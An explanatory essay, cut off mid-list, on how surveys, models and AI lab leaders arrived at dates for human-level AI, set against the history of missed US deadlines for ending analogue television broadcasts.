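# Forecasts of human-level AI around 2050 and the record of past technology predictions

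## What it means to predict a date for human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the tasks people can. For years, AI researchers answering surveys, and the creator of one influential model, put an even chance on reaching it by about 2050. Some critics think that is too early, because confident dates for new technology have often slipped, as the deadlines for all-digital television did. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people see a research result and expect it to change the economy within a few years, when such a change takes decades. Other critics think 2050 is far too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that almost everyone, himself included, had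 expected slower progress. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. One of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for roughly the same thing, could arrive within two to three years (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*).

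### Definitions of human-level AI

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. According to the review, definitions explain only part of the dispute, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates. Language models largely drafted the review, and its authors checked it.

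Many of the dates near 2050 rely on a definition from a series of surveys that began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Besides asking researchers about HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group about full automation of labour, the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore anything in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

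Respondents have dated the full automation of labour much later than the point at which machines can do every task, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and a machine that could do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest, among other explanations, that the word "occupation" brings physical work to mind where "task" does not, and that some respondents pictured employers adopting the machines, although they had been told not to.

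Other forecasters have defined the milestone differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in an earlier survey, defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Luke Muehlhauser made that definition more exact in 2016, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, excluding physical work, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

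| Milestone | Work covered | Standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | As good as a typical human | None |
| HLMI, Muehlhauser | 95% of the occupations on the US government's list | As good as the median paid worker, after at most six months' training | 10,000 times the worker's cost |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than human workers | Below the workers' cost |
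| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below the workers' cost |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Automated Coder, Lifland and colleagues | Coding at the leading AI company | The company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | None |

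The date a forecaster gives for human-level AI depends on the definition she uses. Systems that can prove theorems already exist. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Suppose a later system could do this and every other kind of desk work cheaply, but could not cook a dinner service in a restaurant it had never seen. It would count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which excludes physical work, but not as HLMI under the 2016 survey's definition, which includes it. A forecaster who expects machines to master desk work by 2035 and kitchens by 2050 would therefore give 2035 for AGI and 2050 for HLMI, with the same beliefs about the machines in both cases.

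The example also shows why "human-level" is a slightly misleading name. As Muehlhauser pointed out, by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be far beyond human level at most of the others.

Cost can move a date in the same way. A machine that did everything a worker does at a hundred times the wage would pass Muehlhauser's test but fail the 2016 survey's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more fundamentally that definitions of this kind combine a claim about ability with the economics of using it. An employer may replace a worker with a machine because of price and scale, not because it matches human thought, and a machine may match human thought in areas where nobody is hiring. The paper grants that such a definition may suit a forecast about jobs.

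Some of the earliest current forecasts are for narrower milestones than human-level AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Such a system could still lack everyday physical skills such as cooking. The forecasters think it could quickly lead to much broader systems, so their forecast is still relevant to when human-level AI might arrive.

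### Probabilities and the median date

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, by when and with what probability. A single year is a poor summary of what a careful person believes about the arrival of human-level AI, so survey researchers ask for several dates or probabilities. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and asked others for its chance of arriving within 10, 25 and 50 years. They fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

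An invented forecast of this kind might look as follows.

| By the end of | 2030 | 2038 | 2050 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

The median date is the year by which a forecaster, or a group's combined forecast, gives the event a 50% chance of happening. Here it is 2050. The forecaster thinks arrival is quite possible before 2038 and equally possible after 2080, and sees a 15% chance that it comes after 2100 or never.

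The most likely year, or mode, falls before the median. In the table, the chance of arrival averages about 2% a year up to 2050 and less than 1% a year after that, with the later probability spread over a long tail. Todd points out that the date in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, was a mode, though many readers have taken it for a median.

A median date can also be conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AGI was before 2100, and then in which year it would come, assuming it did. If someone answers 70% to the first question and gives 2050 as the median for the second, they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 70%, or 35%, and their unconditional median is well after 2050.

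Suppose 2051 begins and human-level AI has not arrived. The forecaster in the table gave that outcome a 50% chance, so it does not refute her, but it is weak evidence against her forecast. Take an observer who had trusted her equally with a rival who put the chance by 2050 at only 10%. The rival gave the actual outcome 90% and she gave it 50%, so the observer should now favour the rival by nine to five. The evidence is much stronger against someone who had put the chance by 2050 at 95%, because that person gave the actual outcome only 5%.

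Her own median date would also move, even if she had learned nothing else about AI. Half of her original probability remains, and half of that is on dates up to 2080, so her new median is 2080. A date that keeps receding can be a sign of bad forecasting, but some of the movement comes from ruling out the years that have already passed.

Testing a forecaster's 50% predictions requires scoring many of them together. If she makes a hundred unrelated predictions at 50% each and her probabilities are right, about fifty should come true, and usually between forty and sixty will. If only twenty come true, her probabilities were too high. Ten predictions make a much weaker test, because two or fewer would come true about one time in eighteen even if her probabilities were right. A forecaster is well calibrated if about half of her 50% predictions and about nine in ten of her 90% predictions come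 true.

Asking more people about the same event does not solve this problem. If a thousand researchers each name a date for human-level AI, there is still only one outcome to check them against. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Older predictions help less than their number suggests. Kaj Sotala and others collected 257 predictions about AI for *AI timeline predictions*, but only 95 could be read as dates for human-level AI, and very few of those included a probability.

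### Forecasts and targets

A target is a date someone sets to make something happen, whether or not they expect to meet it. A family may resolve to finish painting the house by Easter but think they have only a one in four chance. Easter is the target and the one in four chance is the forecast. If they are still painting in June, they have missed the target, but the outcome is consistent with their forecast. So we can't tell whether missed government deadlines, such as those for television, were failed predictions without knowing what the people who set them expected.

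Forecasters can also want to influence how people think about AI. In 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 1 January 2050. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) that he meant them to temper inflated expectations. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, Tom's Guide reported. Both men's dates are still forecasts rather than targets, and can prove right or wrong whatever the motive.

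### Feasibility and diffusion

Feasibility is the point at which a technology first works. Diffusion is the spread of a working technology until most people or firms use it. Decades can separate the two, as they have for self-driving cars. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in one of Google's on a Californian highway. By 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. A prediction in 1987 that cars would soon drive themselves was right if it meant feasibility and badly wrong if it meant diffusion.

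The survey questions are about feasibility. For narrow tasks such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, in which a capability first exists, is used in widely used products and workflows, and measurably affects the economy or security. They say computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

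### Vague and testable predictions

A resolution criterion is a test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a prediction came true. "The airport thermometer will show at least 20°C at noon on 1 May" can fail because it has such a criterion, while a vague prediction like "It will warm up soon" can hardly fail.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts that within twelve months a US state will pass a law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents. Anyone will be able to look up whether that happened. Another of its predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Benaich grades his predictions every year, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how he can grade that one when he has not defined AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that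 a system meets its definition. This test still depends on opinion, but everyone knows beforehand that the panel will decide.

Forecasting websites need criteria that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this narrows what is being predicted. The narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the dates on these sites are probably earlier than the dates people would give for AGI in a fuller sense.

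### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the outcome of a new case. For example, a family can estimate how long its loft conversion will take from how long its neighbours' conversions took, rather than from its own plans. The estimate will depend on which neighbours the family counts.

As comparisons for AI, Muehlhauser suggested looking at old long-range forecasts about intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value here because nothing like AGI has happened before. Brooks rejects this kind of argument. When a reader suggested that technology now spreads faster than it used to, he replied that in every one of his examples, people had believed their own time was different.

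## How surveys and models arrived at dates near 2050

The 2050 date was in use before the large surveys made it familiar. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 2011 poll in which Bostrom and Anders Sandberg asked 35 people at a conference when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2050. Other early polls gave varied answers. In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and their median answer was about 50 years away, or 2022. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

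*AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group AI Impacts maintained until 2024, covers 20 such polls. Their median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI range from 2035 to 2074. AI Impacts points out that Michie's respondents put human-level AI further into the future than most later respondents did, although people often assume that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic.

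### The survey of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom sent their own survey to about 550 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and received 170 replies. They asked about HLMI, which they defined as covering most human professions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For each of three probabilities, they gave the year by which they thought HLMI would be that likely to exist, choosing between 2012 and 5000 or ticking "never".

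| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% | Mean year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
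| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

Three of the groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, yet the overall median was 2040. The difference comes from the people at the AGI conferences, who sent 72 of the 170 replies and gave the earliest dates. Without them, the median would have been between 2048 and 2050. AI Impacts expects people who work on general AI to be optimistic, because optimists are more likely to take up such work and because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these people probably also knew the most about the problem.

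The overall mean was 2081, 41 years later than the median. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500. The median is 2040, the middle answer, but the mean is 2133 because one extreme date pulls it up. Respondents to the survey could answer as late as 5000 but no earlier than 2012, so extreme answers could only make the mean later. Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers, which seven people gave for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question. Counting them would have made the medians a little later.

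Müller and Bostrom said their aim was to find out what experts believed, and not to produce well-founded predictions.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Later surveys drew on a larger and more uniform population, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 of them and got 352 replies. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. The survey's definition of HLMI covered every task, a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's.

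*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey of the same kind, whose median forecast was 2060. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the 2024 results only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Year of survey | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
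|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 20% | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 17% | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those surveys, which probably changed many researchers' minds. But AI Impacts also widened its sample from authors at two conferences to authors at five conferences and a journal, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

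A single median also hides how unsure the respondents were. In 2023 their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2186.

The date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2019, which is odd for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues used an easier standard, which should have given an earlier date. Machines had to outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas Grace and colleagues had required every task. Second, researchers had become much more optimistic about some narrower milestones. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 by 2034.

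### Why the survey dates are fragile

The largest problem is the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour, two milestones that sound alike. The dates were 77 years apart in 2016, about 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. A reader of the 2023 survey could quote either 2047 or 2116 as the date when machines would be able to do all human work.

AI Impacts asked some respondents one question and others the other, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. In 2016 Grace and colleagues gave each respondent a random subset of the questions, so the gap between the answers to the two questions is unlikely to come from differences between the respondents. The wording of the question has a large effect on the answers.

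Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do the work of an AI researcher, and the answers make the gap harder to explain. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in North America expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of AI research in about 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Both groups therefore expected machines to beat people at every task decades before machines could do this job, even though the job consists of tasks. AI research involves little physical work, so the suggestion that the word "occupation" brings physical work to mind doesn't explain much of this difference.

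#### Asking for a year or for a probability

Zhang and colleagues found that in a 2019 survey, respondents asked to name years gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities, although a perfectly consistent person would give matching answers to both questions.

For example, if the answers given as probabilities implied a wait of 70 years from 2019, until 2089, the answers given as years would imply a wait of about 30 years, until about 2049. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence on which question gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

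The economist Robin Hanson instead asked roughly ten AI specialists how far their subfields had come towards human ability over the previous 20 years. Most of those whose subfields had not already reached human ability said less than 10%. At 10% every 20 years, getting all the way there would take 200 years. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and AI Impacts saw no sign of such long timelines in the answers, though it had not analysed them carefully.

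The method used to combine the answers seems to matter less for the median. Zhang and colleagues tried more than one, and the median date from the 2019 survey stayed close to 2060, though the methods differed more about years far from the median. The curve the researchers fitted to each person's answers assumes that HLMI will arrive eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks it may never happen.

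#### Who replied

Most people who received these surveys did not answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's, which he called biased and a waste of time. If many other sceptics also declined, the dates are too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three then replied, far too few to settle the question, and two of them expected HLMI earlier than the rest of their group.

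Grace and colleagues left the subject of the survey out of the invitation to try to keep it from affecting who replied. They also compared the people who replied with a sample of those who did not, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This comparison can't show whether the two groups held the same opinions about AI.

The 2024 survey may have the opposite bias. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reported that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its list from. If those researchers share their employers' expectations, a fuller sample would have given an earlier date.

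Where respondents studied may affect their forecasts more than any of this. In 2016, forecasts from respondents who had studied in Asia differed by 44 years from those of respondents who had studied in North America, while seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. A survey that reached more people from one region could therefore report quite a different date even if no one had changed their mind.

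#### The same people three years later

Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match old and new answers for 49 of them. Both surveys defined HLMI the same way. In the little over three years between them, the group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076.

The change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers had grown more pessimistic. It better illustrates how imprecise these dates are, since a shift of more than a decade can easily occur by chance in a group of 49.

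### Cotra's model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a model rather than a survey to reach a date near 2050. In a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning software that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She interpreted this as making the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Because she defined the milestone by its economic effects, her date and the surveys' dates are for somewhat different events.

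Cotra started with her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that computers could match the human brain with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though he thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. She guessed that a transformative system would need about ten times his central figure, because engineers would probably make it less efficient than the brain.

That is the computation needed to run the system. Training it takes far more, and nobody knew how much, so Cotra estimated the amount from six comparisons, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be about right.

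| Anchor | Computation needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Enough for a network on the scale of the brain that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
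| Genome | Enough for a network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the chance that none of the anchors was right.

The lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ operations, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for the first 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) of a person's life. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times as many.

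Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural-network anchors, which lie between these extremes. She used the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how many examples a much larger one would need to learn from, then multiplied that number by the length of each example and by the computation the network does per second. The length of an example, called its horizon, is how long the system must wait to find out how well it did. The wait is almost nothing when learning to predict the next word, but might be a year when learning to run a company. Moving from a short to a medium horizon, or from a medium to a long one, multiplies the total computation by about a thousand.

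She then estimated how fast these amounts would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most anyone would spend on a single training run would be $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. After that it could grow only as fast as the economy.

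If algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, these trends together increase the training that developers can afford about tenfold over the same period. The spending limit takes effect in the early 2040s, after which each tenfold increase takes about four years. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the computation needed therefore moves the date by only about eight years before the limit applies, and by about twelve years afterwards.

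Cotra combined the weighted anchors to calculate, for each year, the probability that the largest affordable training run would be big enough. This probability reached 50% around 2050.

The calculation is explicit, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how the date changes. But Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and more weight on short horizons would have given an earlier date. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the brain's use of computation is a poor guide to how much an artificial system would need, because the two may use it in completely different ways. Cotra also assumed that once enough computation was affordable, researchers would know how to use it.

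#### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that she had lowered the bar. She now thought an AI that could automate AI research might be enough, because it could quickly produce whatever else was needed. She also thought training with short horizons might work better than she had assumed, and AI had continued to improve as developers made models larger.

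In a written discussion in late 2023, she gave a median date of about 2036 for a different milestone, when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely.

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Taken at face value, that evidence would point to a date far earlier than 2050, but she was not giving a new median, and she said that the debate needed much more and better evidence.

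### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, and most of the others were specialists in particular risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants worked alone at first, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

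One question was when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that he would say so by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2100, it passes 50% in the late 2070s. The AI specialists gave AGI a higher chance by 2050.

In the same year that surveyed researchers gave a date of about 2060 and Cotra gave about 2040, these superforecasters gave a later date than either. But they were predicting when Bostrom would say that AGI had arrived. He might wait a while after it did, which would make their date later than one for the technology itself.

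### Dates given in late 2026

The newest large survey puts HLMI at 2042, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before the progress of 2025 and 2026. Todd found that this progress was faster than almost everyone had expected.

An article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, describes a smaller but much more recent poll. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

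This result calls for caution because the sample is small and a researcher could qualify by having contributed to a preprint. The answers are also hard to reconcile. About 52% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but some may not have considered the two questions together.

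#### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Portfolio reported that the typical panelist expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Forecasts like the panel's are easy to misread. The institute described three possible speeds of progress up to 2030, and the experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the fastest. Their average answer was 23%. Readers took this to be the chance of the fast scenario itself, but an expert could give that answer while thinking the scenario very unlikely, if she expected almost a quarter of her colleagues to judge events differently. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, noted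 that the institute had corrected the wording after readers complained.

Forecasting platforms give earlier dates than the large surveys. Sarma and colleagues reported that in early 2026 prediction markets put the arrival of AGI in the 2030s, as did models that, like Cotra's, start from trends in computation. Definitions of AGI vary among these forecasts, and many are easier to meet than the definition of HLMI.

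#### Laboratory leaders

Two founders of Google DeepMind give even earlier dates. One of them, Shane Legg, said in September 2026 that he remained comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. He also said it was too early to claim that anyone had built AGI, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so.

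Legg's date has been unusually stable. He was already giving a date around 2028 on his blog in 2011, when the conference attendees Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed gave 2050.

Demis Hassabis has changed his estimate much more. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested about 2030, Tom's Guide reported. His October estimate of two to three years points to 2028 or 2029. He gave no probability for that date, so it can't be treated as a median. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI. In April he said models still fell short of AGI because they did not keep learning from experience after training, lost track of information over long tasks, and made basic errors in reasoning.

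HLMI requires a machine to do physical work and to cost less than a human worker, but neither man's definition includes these requirements. Their dates could be right even if HLMI arrived in 2042, as the latest survey suggests, or later.

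## Digital television: the dates set and the dates met

In 1997 the US government set 2006 as the year analogue television broadcasts would end. Many stations were still broadcasting in analogue in 2009, and the last of the main ones stopped on 12 June that year. Critics of confident technology dates can fairly call that a miss, but the government had earlier planned on a much later date and brought it forward partly to sell the airwaves that analogue television was using.

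An analogue station sends pictures and sound as a continuously varying signal, while a digital station sends them as ones and zeros, which it can compress to fit more into the same channel. An analogue set needs a converter box to show a digital broadcast, so a station that switched overnight would have lost most of the viewers who watched through an aerial. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, therefore lent each station a second channel so that it could broadcast in both forms until enough viewers had new equipment. The station would then stop its analogue broadcast and give one channel back. The dates in the table are all for this last step.

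| Date set in | Set by | End of analogue broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | FCC | 15 years after the FCC had both a digital standard and a final table of channels |
| April 1997 | FCC | 2006 |
| August 1997 | Congress | End of 2006, or later wherever fewer than 85% of households were ready |
| February 2006 | Congress | 17 February 2009 |
| February 2009 | Congress | 12 June 2009 |

### The 15-year plan

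The FCC began looking for ways to improve television in 1987, mainly through high definition. The Japanese and European high-definition systems of the time used analogue signals. Hart (2010) recounts in *The Transition to Digital Television in the United States* that the company General Instrument announced an all-digital system two days before the FCC's June 1990 deadline for designs. The system could fit a high-definition picture into an ordinary 6-megahertz (MHz) television channel. Al Sikes, the FCC's chairman, soon made it known that he strongly preferred all-digital systems.

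In 1992, with five designs still under test, the FCC made a preliminary decision that the transition should last 15 years, starting when it adopted a standard or when its final table of digital channels took effect, whichever came later. The FCC explained in *Advanced Television Systems and Their Impact Upon the Existing Television Broadcast Service* (1995) that it had expected a firm date to keep administration simple, make sure that stations gave channels back in reasonable time, and let everyone plan. It also knew that it was relying on projections, so it scheduled regular reviews at which it could change the date.

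The groundwork took longer than the competitors had hoped. In February 1993 the FCC's advisers reported that none of the designs was clearly the best, and in May the remaining teams merged into the Grand Alliance. Early in 1995 the group asked for more time because it could not get the encoder, the equipment that compresses the picture, to work properly. The FCC adopted a standard in December 1996 and the table of channels on 3 April 1997. Each delay moved the start of the 15-year plan, so the plan itself was not late.

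### From 15 years to 2006

By July 1995 the FCC saw reasons to expect a faster switch than it had assumed in 1992. Satellite companies were already broadcasting digitally, cable companies were investing in the technology, and broadcasters would have to keep up with both. As more people bought digital equipment of any kind, mass production would lower its price.

The FCC also foresaw the main source of later trouble, which was that some viewers would not hear about the change or could not afford new equipment. At the end of the transition, it might have to choose between cutting off their only free television and letting analogue broadcasts continue, which would prevent anyone else from using the channels. It asked for comments on whether to end the transition when the share of households relying on analogue broadcasts fell to a certain level, instead of on a fixed date.

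Many who replied urged the FCC to postpone choosing a date. A group of broadcasters argued that there were "simply too many unknowns", including the price of digital sets and converters and the number of homes that would buy them. Others suggested tests that the FCC could apply later, such as waiting until the number of digital sets sold reached 70% of the number of homes with television, then allowing three more years.

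The FCC set a date of 2006 anyway, in *Advanced Television Systems* (1997), its order setting the rules for digital broadcasting. It pointed again to competition from satellite and cable, and added that costs were falling. Many stations could put digital equipment on their existing towers, and those that built new ones could rent space on them to mobile phone companies. In a recent survey, 79% of broadcasters had said they planned to convert within five years. Manufacturers had said digital sets would be in shops by Christmas 1998.

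Most of this evidence was about whether stations could broadcast digitally and factories could make the sets. Much less of it was about how soon households would buy them. The FCC expected converter boxes, which would let people keep their old sets, to become much cheaper, but nobody had yet sold any to the public.

The FCC called 2006 a target and promised to review progress every two years and adjust the date if necessary. But it also called 2006 reasonable and thought its rules should enable it to meet that date. So the date was partly a forecast and can fairly be judged as one, though the FCC never gave a probability.

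### Money from the old channels

The airwaves that television used were worth a great deal to mobile phone companies. When the FCC adopted its table of channels, *Press Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (Quello, 1997) gave the goal as recovering 138 MHz, about a third of the 402 MHz that television then occupied. The government could auction most of the recovered airwaves and give some to the police and fire services.

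President Clinton's 1995 plan to balance the budget counted on more than $30 billion from auctions, including the sale of returned analogue licences, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. In March 1996 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress, gave the Senate's budget committee estimates of what two proposed auctions might raise (*Digital Television*, 1996). One would sell the analogue channels that stations returned, and the other would sell the second channels that the FCC was planning to lend them.

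Clinton allotted $5 billion from an auction of channels 60 to 69 before anyone had decided whether to hold one, according to RCR Wireless' *Clinton, APCO, Congress, weigh in on channels 60-69 auction*. James Quello, a former broadcasting executive, had the auction plan taken off an FCC meeting's agenda.

Hart writes that in 1996 Congress, the White House and the FCC began discussing a transition of seven years instead of ten to fifteen. If stations returned their channels sooner, the money from auctioning them would reduce the deficit sooner. Quello objected that people would keep their analogue sets for considerably longer than seven years and would be angry if they had to scrap them early.

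Pressure to balance the federal budget probably explains why officials settled on an optimistic date when so many commenters had told them it was too early to choose one. Quick recovery of the airwaves was one of the two main goals of the FCC's 1997 order, and the seven-year proposal came when both parties were looking for ways to balance the budget by 2002. But the FCC did not cite auction revenue when it explained its choice of 2006, and in 1995 it had already begun to expect a faster transition for technical and commercial reasons.

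Quello did not repeat his objection in 1997. The *Separate Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* supported the order that contained the 2006 target. His only complaint about timing was that the FCC had given stations a schedule for building their digital transmitters, which he thought unnecessary because broadcasters were eager to convert. He was wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, about three-quarters of the 1,240 full-power commercial stations missed their May 2002 deadline.

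### The 85% exception

A few months after the FCC chose 2006, Congress made it law in the Balanced Budget Act of 1997. (Hart says the date came from an intelligence reform act, but official documents agree on the budget act.) Congress also added exceptions. The auditors who work for Congress listed them in GAO's *Telecommunications* (2002), where GAO is the agency now called the Government Accountability Office. The FCC had to grant stations more time in any local market where one of these conditions applied:

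- a station belonging to one of the four largest networks was not yet broadcasting digitally;
- converter boxes were not generally available;
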